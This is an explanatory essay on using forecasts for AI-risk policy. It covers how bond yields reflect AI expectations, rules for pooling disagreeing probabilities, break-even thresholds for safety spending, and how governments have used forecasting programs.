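- Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Maresca's model, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI could shift wealth to people who own risky assets and leave the people who buy safe bonds worse off.
- Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that AI-driven growth could improve government finances and make Treasury bonds safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents the falling yields as a puzzle that this could solve.
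- Caballero suggests that AI's gains may go to wealthy households that save a lot, which would raise demand for safe assets.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone can download. A theory in which AI progress always moves rates in one direction can't explain both.

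The predicted direction of interest rates depends heavily on the model. In Maresca (2025), published a year before the paper that predicted falling rates, households race to build up wealth before AI arrives, which could push rates up well before any breakthrough. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) instead infers expectations from AI companies' spending. Its model implies long-term growth of about 7% a year, with large risks, but raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point. If the model is right, bond yields could barely change even if investors expected AI to transform the economy.

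Long-term rates also respond to many things besides AI. Reuters suggested in a column that bond markets may finally be adjusting to AI spending, but named oil-driven inflation as another cause of the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate within the Federal Reserve about AI's effect on the underlying interest rate, and cite one governor who argued that tariffs were pushing it down strongly. Anyone who says that "the bond market doesn't believe in AI risk" should state which model they are using, how large a rise it predicts and how they ruled out the other causes.

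## Combining forecasts that disagree

Suppose three forecasters answer the same question on the same day with 10%, 20% and 60%. The mean of their answers is 30%, the median is 20%, and another common pooling rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives 26%. Few decisions would depend on which of these rules someone used, but with the very small probabilities common in AI risk, the choice can make the combined forecast several times larger or smaller.

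### What each rule assumes

The geometric mean of odds turns each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

$$o=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n},\qquad p=\frac{o}{1+o}$$

In the example the odds are 0.11, 0.25 and 1.5. They multiply to 0.042, and the cube root is 0.35, or 26%.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) explains that rules of this kind treat disagreement as noise, or random errors that cancel out. In data from the geopolitical tournament, plain averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Markets and some of the more complex formulas also reduced bias and used more of the information that different forecasters had. If forecasters disagree because each has a different piece of evidence, an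 average loses part of that evidence.

Other rules give some answers more weight than others:

$$p=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights w can reflect each person's past accuracy, and discarding an old answer means setting its weight to zero. (Cooke's weights do the same job with test questions.)

Extremizing comes last. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

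$$t(p)=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

which raises the odds to the power a. When a is 1, nothing changes. When a is 2, a pooled forecast of 30% becomes 16% and one of 70% becomes 84%.

Their first reason is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the right answer is 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so random errors pull the mean toward the middle. The second is that sensible people give less extreme forecasts because they know they are missing information. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident. The first problem affects only the mean, while the second also affects the median.

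Baron and colleagues looked for the best value of the extremizing parameter *a* on 80 yes-or-no questions from the tournament's first year. For people who rated themselves less expert on a question, it was 3.08 for the mean forecast and 2.34 for the median. For the more expert half, it was 2.43 and 1.78, presumably because they thought they were missing less information. Extremizing cut the Brier score of the less expert group's mean forecast by 29%, but this overstates the benefit because the same questions were used to choose *a* and to test it.

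| Rule | What it assumes | Needs past outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Disagreement is random error, or one of several rival views is right | No |
| Median | Errors are as likely to be high as low | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | Errors are symmetric in log odds, so a very low answer deserves a lot of influence | No |
| Weights by past accuracy | Skill on settled questions carries over to this one | Yes |
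| Discarding old answers | Newer answers already reflect the older evidence | Yes, to choose the cutoff |
| Extremizing | People hold separate evidence and started near 50% | Yes, to choose a |

### Traders who also stated their beliefs

Dana and colleagues provide the best demonstration of the full method. The Good Judgment Project had randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a prediction market on world affairs. Before each order, they had to state the probability of the event from 0 to 100. The market price and the stated beliefs therefore came from the same people, at the same moment, with the same information on the screen.

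The researchers pooled the beliefs on 113 questions, using settings they had chosen on earlier data. They kept the most recent 20% of answers, weighted them by past accuracy and extremized the result with a = 2. To set the weights, they scored each forecaster's record from 0.1 (worst) to 1 (best) and raised the score to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst.

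| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain average of beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the fully pooled beliefs | 0.210 |

The plain average alone would have made markets look much better than asking people. Dropping stale answers and favoring people with good records accounted for about nine-tenths of the improvement over that average, and extremizing accounted for the rest. Extremizing contributed much less than in Baron's data, perhaps because the skilled people's fresh answers were already fairly confident.

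The last two rows of beliefs look equally good, but only the average of price and beliefs was significantly better than the price alone (p = 0.004, compared with 0.15 for the beliefs). Half of that average is the price itself, so its lead varies less from question to question. It did better than the price on 85% of the questions. (The paper describes the beliefs' lead over the price as a 12% reduction in Brier score, but the scores in the table imply 7.5%.)

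Beliefs helped most when settlement was far off and few people were trading. In the first half of a question's life, beliefs scored 0.232 and the price scored 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, the price was slightly more accurate, scoring 0.185 against 0.191 for beliefs. According to the paper's fitted line, beliefs were more accurate than the price when settlement was more than about three months away, or more than about seven weeks away if the gap between bid and ask was 10 points. So an organizer who can't keep asking should ask early. Adding beliefs only during each question's first 30 days gave about half the full benefit.

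The traders could see the price when they stated their beliefs, so a survey of people who never looked at the market might do worse. But the result is good evidence that averaging two imperfect methods can beat a market, even when the methods overlap a lot.

### The same recipe on AI risk

The two sides of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk ended with forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. Applying the rules to these forecasts gives the following results.

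| Pooling rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean (also the median, with only two numbers) | 10.1% |
| Mean, extremized with a = 1.5 | 3.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| Mean, extremized with a = 2, as in the traders' study | 1.2% |
| Mean, extremized with a = 3.08, as for Baron's less expert group | 0.12% |

The mean is six times the geometric mean. The last row gives the skeptics' forecast, the same result as leaving out the concerned group. Each of these values of a has worked well in some setting, but only on ordinary questions that resolved. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* lists this free choice of a among the reasons to be skeptical of extremizing in general. There are no outcomes for AI catastrophe that could narrow the choice or show how much extra weight superforecasters deserve.

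Discarding old answers is the safest step in the method, as long as it doesn't remove everyone on one side of the disagreement. If the skeptics answered in May and the concerned group in June, keeping only the newest half of the answers would leave just the concerned group's forecast of 20%.

### Separate evidence, shared evidence and rival models

Even with the right value of a, the formula can push a small probability in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters both say 5%. Bayes' rule gives three very different pooled answers, depending on what they based their forecasts on.

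| How the two forecasters reached 5% | Correct pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Both started at 50% and found separate evidence against the event | 0.28% |
| Both relied on exactly the same evidence | 5% |
| Both started at 1% and found separate evidence for the event | 22% |

In the first case, each forecaster's evidence cut the odds from 1 to 0.053, so using both pieces cuts them to 0.053², or 0.0028. The extremizing formula gives the same result when a is 2. In the third case, each forecaster's evidence raised the odds about fivefold, so together they raise them 27-fold, from 0.010 to 0.27. The forecast should therefore have more than quadrupled, but extremizing would have lowered it.

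*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. When forecasters hold separate evidence, each forecast includes some of the base rate, so the average gives the base rate too much weight, and extremizing corrects this. When they share evidence, less correction is needed, and the average may even need to move back toward the base rate.

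According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because its members know a lot and share it. AI risk specialists have mostly read the same papers and heard the same arguments, so they are more like such a team than like a group of strangers who each have different information. People also disagree about the base rate. For those who start near zero, based on the record of past technologies, evidence of danger should move a pooled forecast up, while someone who starts at 50% would move the same forecast down.

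Newer formulas don't avoid this problem. *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* describes a rule that needs no past outcomes and attributes excessive disagreement to noise, but it requires the probability that forecasters started from. Satopää and colleagues tested the rule on a geopolitical forecasting tournament that hadn't recorded this probability, so they used 50%. That default is harmless enough for geopolitical questions, but it could dominate a forecast of extinction.

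The 20% and 0.12% are different again, because neither side was missing a clue that the other had kept secret. After weeks of discussion they still had rival models of how the world responds to advanced AI. If one model is roughly right and we don't know which, the pooled probability is the mean, weighted by how plausible each model is. Giving the concerned side a weight of w gives

$$p = 20\%\times w + 0.12\%\times(1-w)$$

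Equal weights give 10.1%. Matching the geometric mean's 1.7% requires a weight of 8% on the concerned side, and matching the other rule's 3.6% requires about 18%. Someone who chooses either rule on technical grounds has, in effect, decided that the concerned side is probably wrong. They may have good reasons for thinking so, but they should state them.

### The argument over small probabilities

*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the general case for the mean. (Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds.) One argument is that probabilities have to add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The mean gives each event a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, so the total is only 97.4%. Commenters suggested scaling the forecasts up to total 100%, but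 then the forecast for one event depends on whether anybody asked about the others.

A second argument against the geometric mean is that one careless forecaster can pull it close to zero, even when the rest of the panel sees a serious risk. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%. If the second changes to 0.0000000001%, the arithmetic mean barely moves, from 5.05% to 5%, while the geometric mean falls from about 1% to 0.00003%. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other forecasts.

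Supporters of the geometric mean see the same behavior as an advantage, since a person who gives a tiny number may have strong evidence that barely affects the arithmetic mean. One commenter simulated experts who all watch the same evidence come in but stop watching at different times. Those who watch longest know the most and tend to give the most extreme forecasts, so averaging log odds gives them more influence. Averaging log odds beat the arithmetic mean across a wide range of settings. Extremizing would have made no sense there, because the experts' evidence overlapped as much as possible.

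A single high forecast can also distort the mean. If nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and one says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million, and the median is right. But another commenter imagined nine people giving similarly tiny odds of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, while the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every variant of the COVID-19 virus. The numbers are much the same, but this time the outlier should be believed. No formula can distinguish these cases without information about where the numbers came from.

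When new evidence arrives, the combined forecast can depend on whether we pool before or after each side updates. Suppose both sides think a new finding is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If we pool 20% and 0.12% using the geometric mean of odds, the forecast rises from 1.7% to 4.9% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 25% if we pool first and 22% if each side updates first. To make both orders give 25%, we also have to raise the concerned side's weight from 50% to 58%, which reflects the higher probability it gave the finding in advance.

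Theory supports the mean and the geometric mean under different conditions. *Support for geometric pooling* cites a proof that, when experts share a starting probability, a weighted mean can't match the Bayesian answer except in trivial cases. This counts against the mean when experts have separate evidence, but much less when the forecasts come from rival models with different starting probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* links the choice to how forecasts are scored. The mean protects best against a bad Brier score, and the geometric mean against a bad logarithmic score. The Brier score hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 1%, so it makes sense that the mean is also insensitive to that difference.

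The geometric mean seems to work better on ordinary questions. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reports that medians and averaged log odds consistently beat averaged probabilities on Metaculus for single yes-or-no questions. But those questions have resolved, and most had forecasts well above 0.12%.

The median can also be unstable when a group splits into two camps of similar size. If six panelists say 20% and five say 0.12%, the median is 20%. If a skeptic who says 0.12% replaces one of the six, the median falls to 0.12%. The same change moves the mean only from 11% to 9%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, from 2.2% to 1.3%. The median protects well against typing errors and wild guesses within a camp, but when two camps are close in size, it depends mostly on which panelists agreed to take part.

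For AI catastrophe, a sensible compromise is to take the median or geometric mean of forecasts from people who broadly share a model of the risk, then combine the results from rival models using an arithmetic mean with stated weights. The median prevents one person's forecast of zero from overriding the rest of their group, and the weighted mean prevents one group's confidence from overriding the other group's forecast.

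### Counting the same evidence twice

Three sources that agree are less reassuring if they have read one another. Suppose a market stands at 10%. Survey respondents would say 30% on their own evidence, but they see the price and move halfway toward it, to 20%. An AI forecaster reads both and answers 15%. The mean of the three is 15%, which looks like a balanced summary. In fact the market's 10% has three-quarters of the weight:

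| Source | Forecast | Share from the market | Share from the survey's own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Survey | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| AI forecaster | 15% | 75% | 25% |
| **Mean** | **15%** | **75%** | **25%** |

Averaging the two independent views would give 20%. Extremizing makes the problem worse because it treats the three answers as separate confirmations. With a = 1.5, the 15% becomes 7%, which is lower than any of the three forecasts.

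Traders also read surveys. If they see the survey's 20% and bid the market price up to 15%, the next respondents will see a price closer to their own view and feel more certain. The two numbers converge even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. AI forecasters can add many more seemingly independent forecasts at almost no cost, and some of them follow the market price almost exactly.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, often "remarkably" few. In the simplest case, n equally accurate sources have errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair. They are then worth

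$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8, and even a thousand are worth less than two. Finding one source with different evidence would do more than adding hundreds of similar ones.

The best way to limit a market's influence on a survey is to collect each person's private estimate before they see the market price, as a structured panel does, and then let them revise it. With both answers saved, an analyst can pool the first estimates and measure how far the price moved people. A survey that has only the revised answers can still be useful, but it belongs in the same group as the market.

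### A procedure for combining them

1. List what each group of forecasters could see when they answered, including other forecasts. Put sources that read one another, or that rely on the same few reports, in one group. Do this before comparing the numbers, because splitting a favored group in two would double its weight.
2. Pool within each group. Drop answers that predate important news, and use skill weights only if people have records on similar questions. The median is a reasonable default.
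3. Combine the groups with both the mean and the geometric mean of odds. With three or more groups, add the median. Extremize only if the groups have separate evidence and past questions of the same kind show how much is right.
4. If the results are close, publish one of them and name the rule. If the rule decides the result, publish each group's forecast and the range across rules.

Suppose an analyst has five made-up forecasts of a serious AI incident next year.

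| Source | Forecast | Other forecasts they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 10% | The website's |
| Forecasting website | 12% | The market's |
| First AI forecaster | 10% | The market's and the website's |
| Second AI forecaster | 11% | The market's and the website's |
| Specialist panel | 30% | None |

The plain mean of all five forecasts is 14.6%. But the first four belong together, with a median of 10.5%, and the panel forms a second group at 30%. The mean of the two groups is 20%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 18%. In this case, the choice of grouping affects the result more than the choice of averaging rule, and the analyst can publish "about 20%, using the mean of two groups at 10.5% and 30%".

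Grouping doesn't help with the adversarial collaboration, since there are only two groups. The published version would be "20% among the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics; pooled, 1.7% to 10.1% depending on the rule". A reader who wants one number from that range has to decide how plausible each side's model is.

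## Making a decision when the numbers still disagree

An official with one estimate of 0.38% and another of 3% needs to choose between them only if the right decision depends on which is correct. A short calculation can show whether it does.

### Finding the threshold

Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk of an event that would cause a loss of L. If the event has probability p, the measure prevents a loss of p × r × L on average. It pays for itself when this is more than C, or when

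$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

A $1 billion program that removes 10% of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster breaks even if the disaster has a 1% probability. At 3%, the program prevents $3 billion of losses on average, so it is worth funding. At 0.38%, it prevents only $380 million, which is $620 million less than it costs.

| Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
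|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| $1 billion | 10% | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| $5 billion | 10% | 5% | Don't act | Don't act |
| $100 million | 1% | 1% | Don't act | Act |

The disagreement affects only the second and fourth rows. The fourth row also shows that a low price isn't enough, because a cheap measure that does little can have the same threshold as an expensive one that does more.

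The probability has to cover the years in which the measure works. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A measure with a 1% threshold that lasts until 2100 is worthwhile in both cases. If it expires in 2030, the chances by then are 0.08% and 1%, so the measure falls short if progress is slow and only just reaches its threshold if progress is rapid.

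### What the formula leaves out

A loss of $1 trillion is about $125 for each person alive, which is far too little for human extinction. If L is a thousand times larger, the threshold falls to 0.001% and both estimates favor acting. But with a large enough L, almost any spending passes the test. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the common argument that preparing too little for AI is worse than preparing too much. Officials choosing between measures against the same risk can avoid the problem by comparing how much risk each removes per dollar, since p and L are the same for all of them. The probability matters again when they have to divide a budget between AI and pandemics.

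C is also easy to underestimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that too much caution causes harms that are spread out and hard to see, such as compliance work that favors large companies and research that nobody does. If a testing law costs the government $1 billion and companies another $3 billion, its threshold is 4%, which is higher than either estimate.

Nobody knows r exactly, but an average estimate is good enough if r is unrelated to p. The two may be linked, though, because people who think advanced AI is very dangerous may also think that ordinary testing won't stop it. If the people who say 3% expect the program to remove only 2% of the risk, their threshold is 5%. Their estimate is below that, so they should oppose the program even though they are more worried. It therefore makes sense to ask each group for its own r.

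The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. Most people would rather take the certain loss, which is why they buy insurance, and a government that feels the same way should act at a lower probability. Irreversible harm, such as extinction, is another reason to act early, at least when the measure is easy to undo, like a testing law that Parliament can repeal if it turns out to be unnecessary.

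The answer also depends on who pays. Suppose an AI company would bear the program's full $1 billion cost, but could lose at most $50 billion in a disaster before going bankrupt. Its threshold is 20%, so it would refuse even if it agreed with the experts. A regulator therefore can't conclude from a company's refusal that the company thinks the risk is low.

### What better information is worth

Suppose an official gives each estimate a 50% chance of being right. The average risk is 1.69%, so the $1 billion program is worth funding, with an expected net gain of $690 million. Knowing which estimate was right would let the official cancel the program if the risk was only 0.38%. There is a 50% chance that this would save a net $620 million, so the information is worth $310 million.

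A real study will sometimes point to the wrong answer. If it is right 75% of the time and it supports the lower estimate, the remaining risk is

$$0.25 \times 3\% + 0.75 \times 0.38\% \approx 1.04\%$$

This estimate is still above the threshold, so the official would fund the program whatever the study found, and the study is worth nothing. A study that is right 90% of the time could lower the estimated risk to 0.64%, which would change the decision, so it is worth about $180 million. If waiting a year for the result reduces the program's benefit by a tenth, the study's value falls to about $40 million.

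The track record on AI questions favors the experts by about 3 to 1 if all the benchmark results count as a single test. That is about as informative as the 75% study, and it supports funding the program, which the official would have done anyway. Another round of benchmark forecasts probably isn't worth waiting for in this case.

Some decisions can be split into stages. Sarma and colleagues recommend building things that are useful on any timeline, such as the expertise to test AI systems, and tying costlier steps to triggers agreed in advance. Their triggers include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. They would base security rules on the abilities AI systems demonstrate, and job programs on observed effects such as layoffs. They concede that if AI advances fast enough, there may be no time to respond after a trigger.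 The response should therefore be ready before the trigger is met, with the money approved and the rules drafted.

### Matching the method to the decision

| Decision depends on | Use first | Check against | Cost and speed | Evidence for this advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A near-term event that is easy to check, such as a model release by March | A prediction poll of a few dozen people with good records | The bid and ask in a busy market, or a team of top AI forecasters | Days, if the forecasters are already recruited; the market price is free | Strong for world affairs, moderate for AI |
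| A capability threshold within two years | A recent survey of AI experts | Trends from two different start dates, and superforecasters | About a month to collect answers | Moderate; experts have been closer, but their successes mostly reflect one surprise |
| A rare accident, such as AI causing a major blackout next year | A structured expert panel that also answers test questions | Superforecasters who haven't seen the panel's answers | One to three months, and many hours of specialists' time | Fairly weak; it comes from laboratory tests and other fields |
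| A century-scale catastrophe | Separate medians from groups with rival views | The threshold calculation for each group | Weeks for a survey; two months and 30 to 80 hours a person for a long debate | Very weak; nobody can score the forecasts |
| A choice between policies | A panel's forecast for each policy, assuming immediate adoption | A randomized pilot, where possible | Weeks for the forecasts, often a year or more for a pilot | Weak; mostly theory and small experiments |

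The first row puts polls ahead of markets because many AI contracts have few traders, even though the two methods nearly tied in the geopolitical tournament. If a contract has many traders and settles next week, its price is a good starting point.

AI forecasters are cheap enough to use as an extra check on most short-term questions. But Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that forecasts are often valuable because of the thinking that goes into them. An official who gets only a number from a machine misses that thinking, and may be unable to explain the decision when circumstances change.

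### How institutions have used forecasts

Forecasting programs have usually found plenty of forecasters but few officials who use the results. The US intelligence community's classified market is the best-studied example. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their mandate.

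The officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed described other barriers besides bureaucratic politics and a lack of interest in probabilities. Nearly half (48%) said that colleagues didn't appreciate how accurate the forecasts were. One analyst had assumed that the participants were bored colleagues without a real job. Only 8% of the officials thought the systems were too hard to use.

Another official said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is often true, but it depends on the threshold for acting. Both numbers justify a measure with a 1% threshold, but only 40% justifies one with a 30% threshold. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* similarly argues that nobody fights over single-digit percentages, and that forecasts help most when they reveal that two colleagues are 40 points apart. For AI catastrophe, however,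 a gap of 2.6 points can reverse a billion-dollar decision.

Sixty percent of the officials in the study would require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared this would become a formality. Many interviewees thought the programs needed a senior official who wanted the forecasts and controlled a budget. The interviewees all knew the programs already, so they may not be typical, but their advice fits what happened to the market.

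A later American program began as Georgetown University's Foretell, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and moved to RAND in 2024. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) describes forecasts that went to researchers studying China's ability to make advanced chipmaking tools and Russian disinformation in Germany. RAND expects some of this work to inform policy, but the overview doesn't mention a decision that a forecast changed. The program has since closed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions.

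Britain's government launched a prediction poll, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecasting events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Within a year it had 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries. INFER (2023) put the number at 2,000 when it and Cosmic Bazaar agreed to compare their forecasts on identical science and technology questions. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, present Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States, but the evidence they give for its success is mainly that many people take part.

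The safety frameworks of leading AI companies mostly respond to what a model can already do. Sarma and colleagues explain that stricter protections apply once a model shows a specific dangerous ability. Forecasts can still help a company decide when its tests and safeguards have to be ready. Swift Centre's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a more direct attempt to use forecasts. The center published forecasts for five AI scenarios and asked competitors to turn them into policy advice on a four-page template. The advice was meant for an official with 15 minutes to read it and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

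The clearest cases of forecasts changing decisions come from business and finance. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving, and the US chip industry then used it as the baseline for its shared research plans. Traders and firms also use the chances of interest rate cuts implied by market prices to decide how to hedge.

| Forecasts | Furthest reported effect | Changed a decision? |
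|---|---|---|
| US classified market | Citations in 10 to 20 finished reports | None reported |
| INFER and RAND | Used in research and to raise awareness among officials | None reported |
| Cosmic Bazaar | Wide participation across government | None reported |
| Moore's Law | Baseline for the chip industry's research plans | Yes |
| Market-implied chances of rate cuts | Traders and firms hedged their risks | Yes |

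Intelligence forecasts may have changed decisions that remain secret. But in both successful cases, the users already had a decision that depended on the number. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* questions the common assumption that policymakers will use accurate forecasts once somebody publishes them, and the American experience also gives reason to doubt it. An AI forecasting program should probably start with an official who has a decision to make, and write its questions around the threshold that would change that decision.

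Speed also matters. Czech Priorities' *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* suggests using tournaments with short, attractive questions to find good forecasters, then having a small group of them quickly answer officials' harder questions.

### How publishing a forecast can distort it

A published probability can change the behavior it is meant to predict. After Joe Biden's poor debate in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that he would leave the presidential race rose from about 19% to 50% by the next day. Nechepurenko argues that such prices become focal points, which donors, journalists and party leaders watch because they know that others are watching. But the same people had seen the debate, so the price's influence is hard to isolate. Nechepurenko concedes that the size of the effect is unknown.

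A price can also attract the most attention when it is least reliable. Donald Trump's price rose by about 11 cents right after the debate, but only 2 cents of that remained four hours later. It rose by the same amount after the attempt to assassinate him in July, and that increase lasted. Someone who quoted the first price after either event couldn't have known whether the increase would last.

Sarma and colleagues expect AI forecasts to have similar effects. A prediction that powerful AI is close can attract money and talent that speed its development, while one that it is far away can make governments complacent.

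A warning can also prevent the event it describes. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 20% if a ministry does nothing and 5% if it acts, and the ministry will act if the published forecast is above 10%. If forecasters publish 20%, the ministry acts and the true chance becomes 5%. If they publish 5%, the ministry does nothing and the chance stays at 20%. No single number can be correct once it is published. The solution is to publish both forecasts, 20% without action and 5% with it, and to score only the one that applies. (Both have to describe the action's effect, rather than what a decision to act would reveal about the danger.)

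People with an interest in the answer may also pay for a forecast. They can move a market price by trading, but choosing which panel to publish is cheaper and harder to notice. If a company commissions five honest panels and publishes only the lowest estimate, there is a 76% chance that this estimate is in the bottom quarter of what such panels normally produce. To prevent this, the sponsor can register the question and the panel before anyone answers, and commit to publishing the result.

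Sponsors can also influence the data behind a forecast. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Forecasters who used that score as a starting point should have been told about OpenAI's involvement, though it doesn't prove the score was misleading.

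### What a decision memo should state

Ciocca and colleagues asked officials what they wanted from forecasts. Most preferred percentages to words, which are less precise. When asked what "moderately likely" meant, most gave answers between 50% and 75%. One official suggested rounding to the nearest 5% to avoid implying too much precision. This is sensible for elections, but it would turn estimates of 3% and 0.38% into 5% and zero. Rounding small risks to one significant figure (3% and 0.4%) keeps the difference visible.

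Officials also wanted to know who had made the forecast, why they were chosen and why analysts disagreed with it. This made-up memo includes those details along with the threshold.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision, the deadline and who is responsible | The minister must decide by 31 March whether to fund a $1 billion AI testing program |
| The threshold and its assumptions | 1%, if the program removes 10% of the risk of a $1 trillion loss; 5% if it removes only 2% |
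| Each group's estimate, the exact question and the date | Extinction from AI by 2100: AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4%, asked in 2022 |
| What each estimate implies | Fund the program at 3%; reject it at 0.4% |
| Why the groups disagree | Mostly over what advanced AI would do once it exists |
| Who paid for the numbers | A testing company that hopes to win the contract supplied the 10% figure |
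| What would change the advice | A pilot showing that the program removes less than about 3% of the risk, which would make it too expensive even at the experts' estimate |
| When to review it | In a year, or sooner if an AI system meets an agreed trigger |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* also proposes reviewing how forecasts influenced decisions and what happened afterward. The official can make that possible by writing down a recommendation before seeing the forecasts and comparing it with the final one.

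The example memo isn't ready for the minister. The 2022 estimates are too old under the rule for replacing forecasts, and they are about extinction, while the program is meant to prevent a $1 trillion disaster. The official should ask both groups how likely that disaster is and get an estimate of the program's effect from someone who won't bid for the contract. In the meantime, the ministry can fund any part of the program that is worth its cost even if the lower estimate is right.
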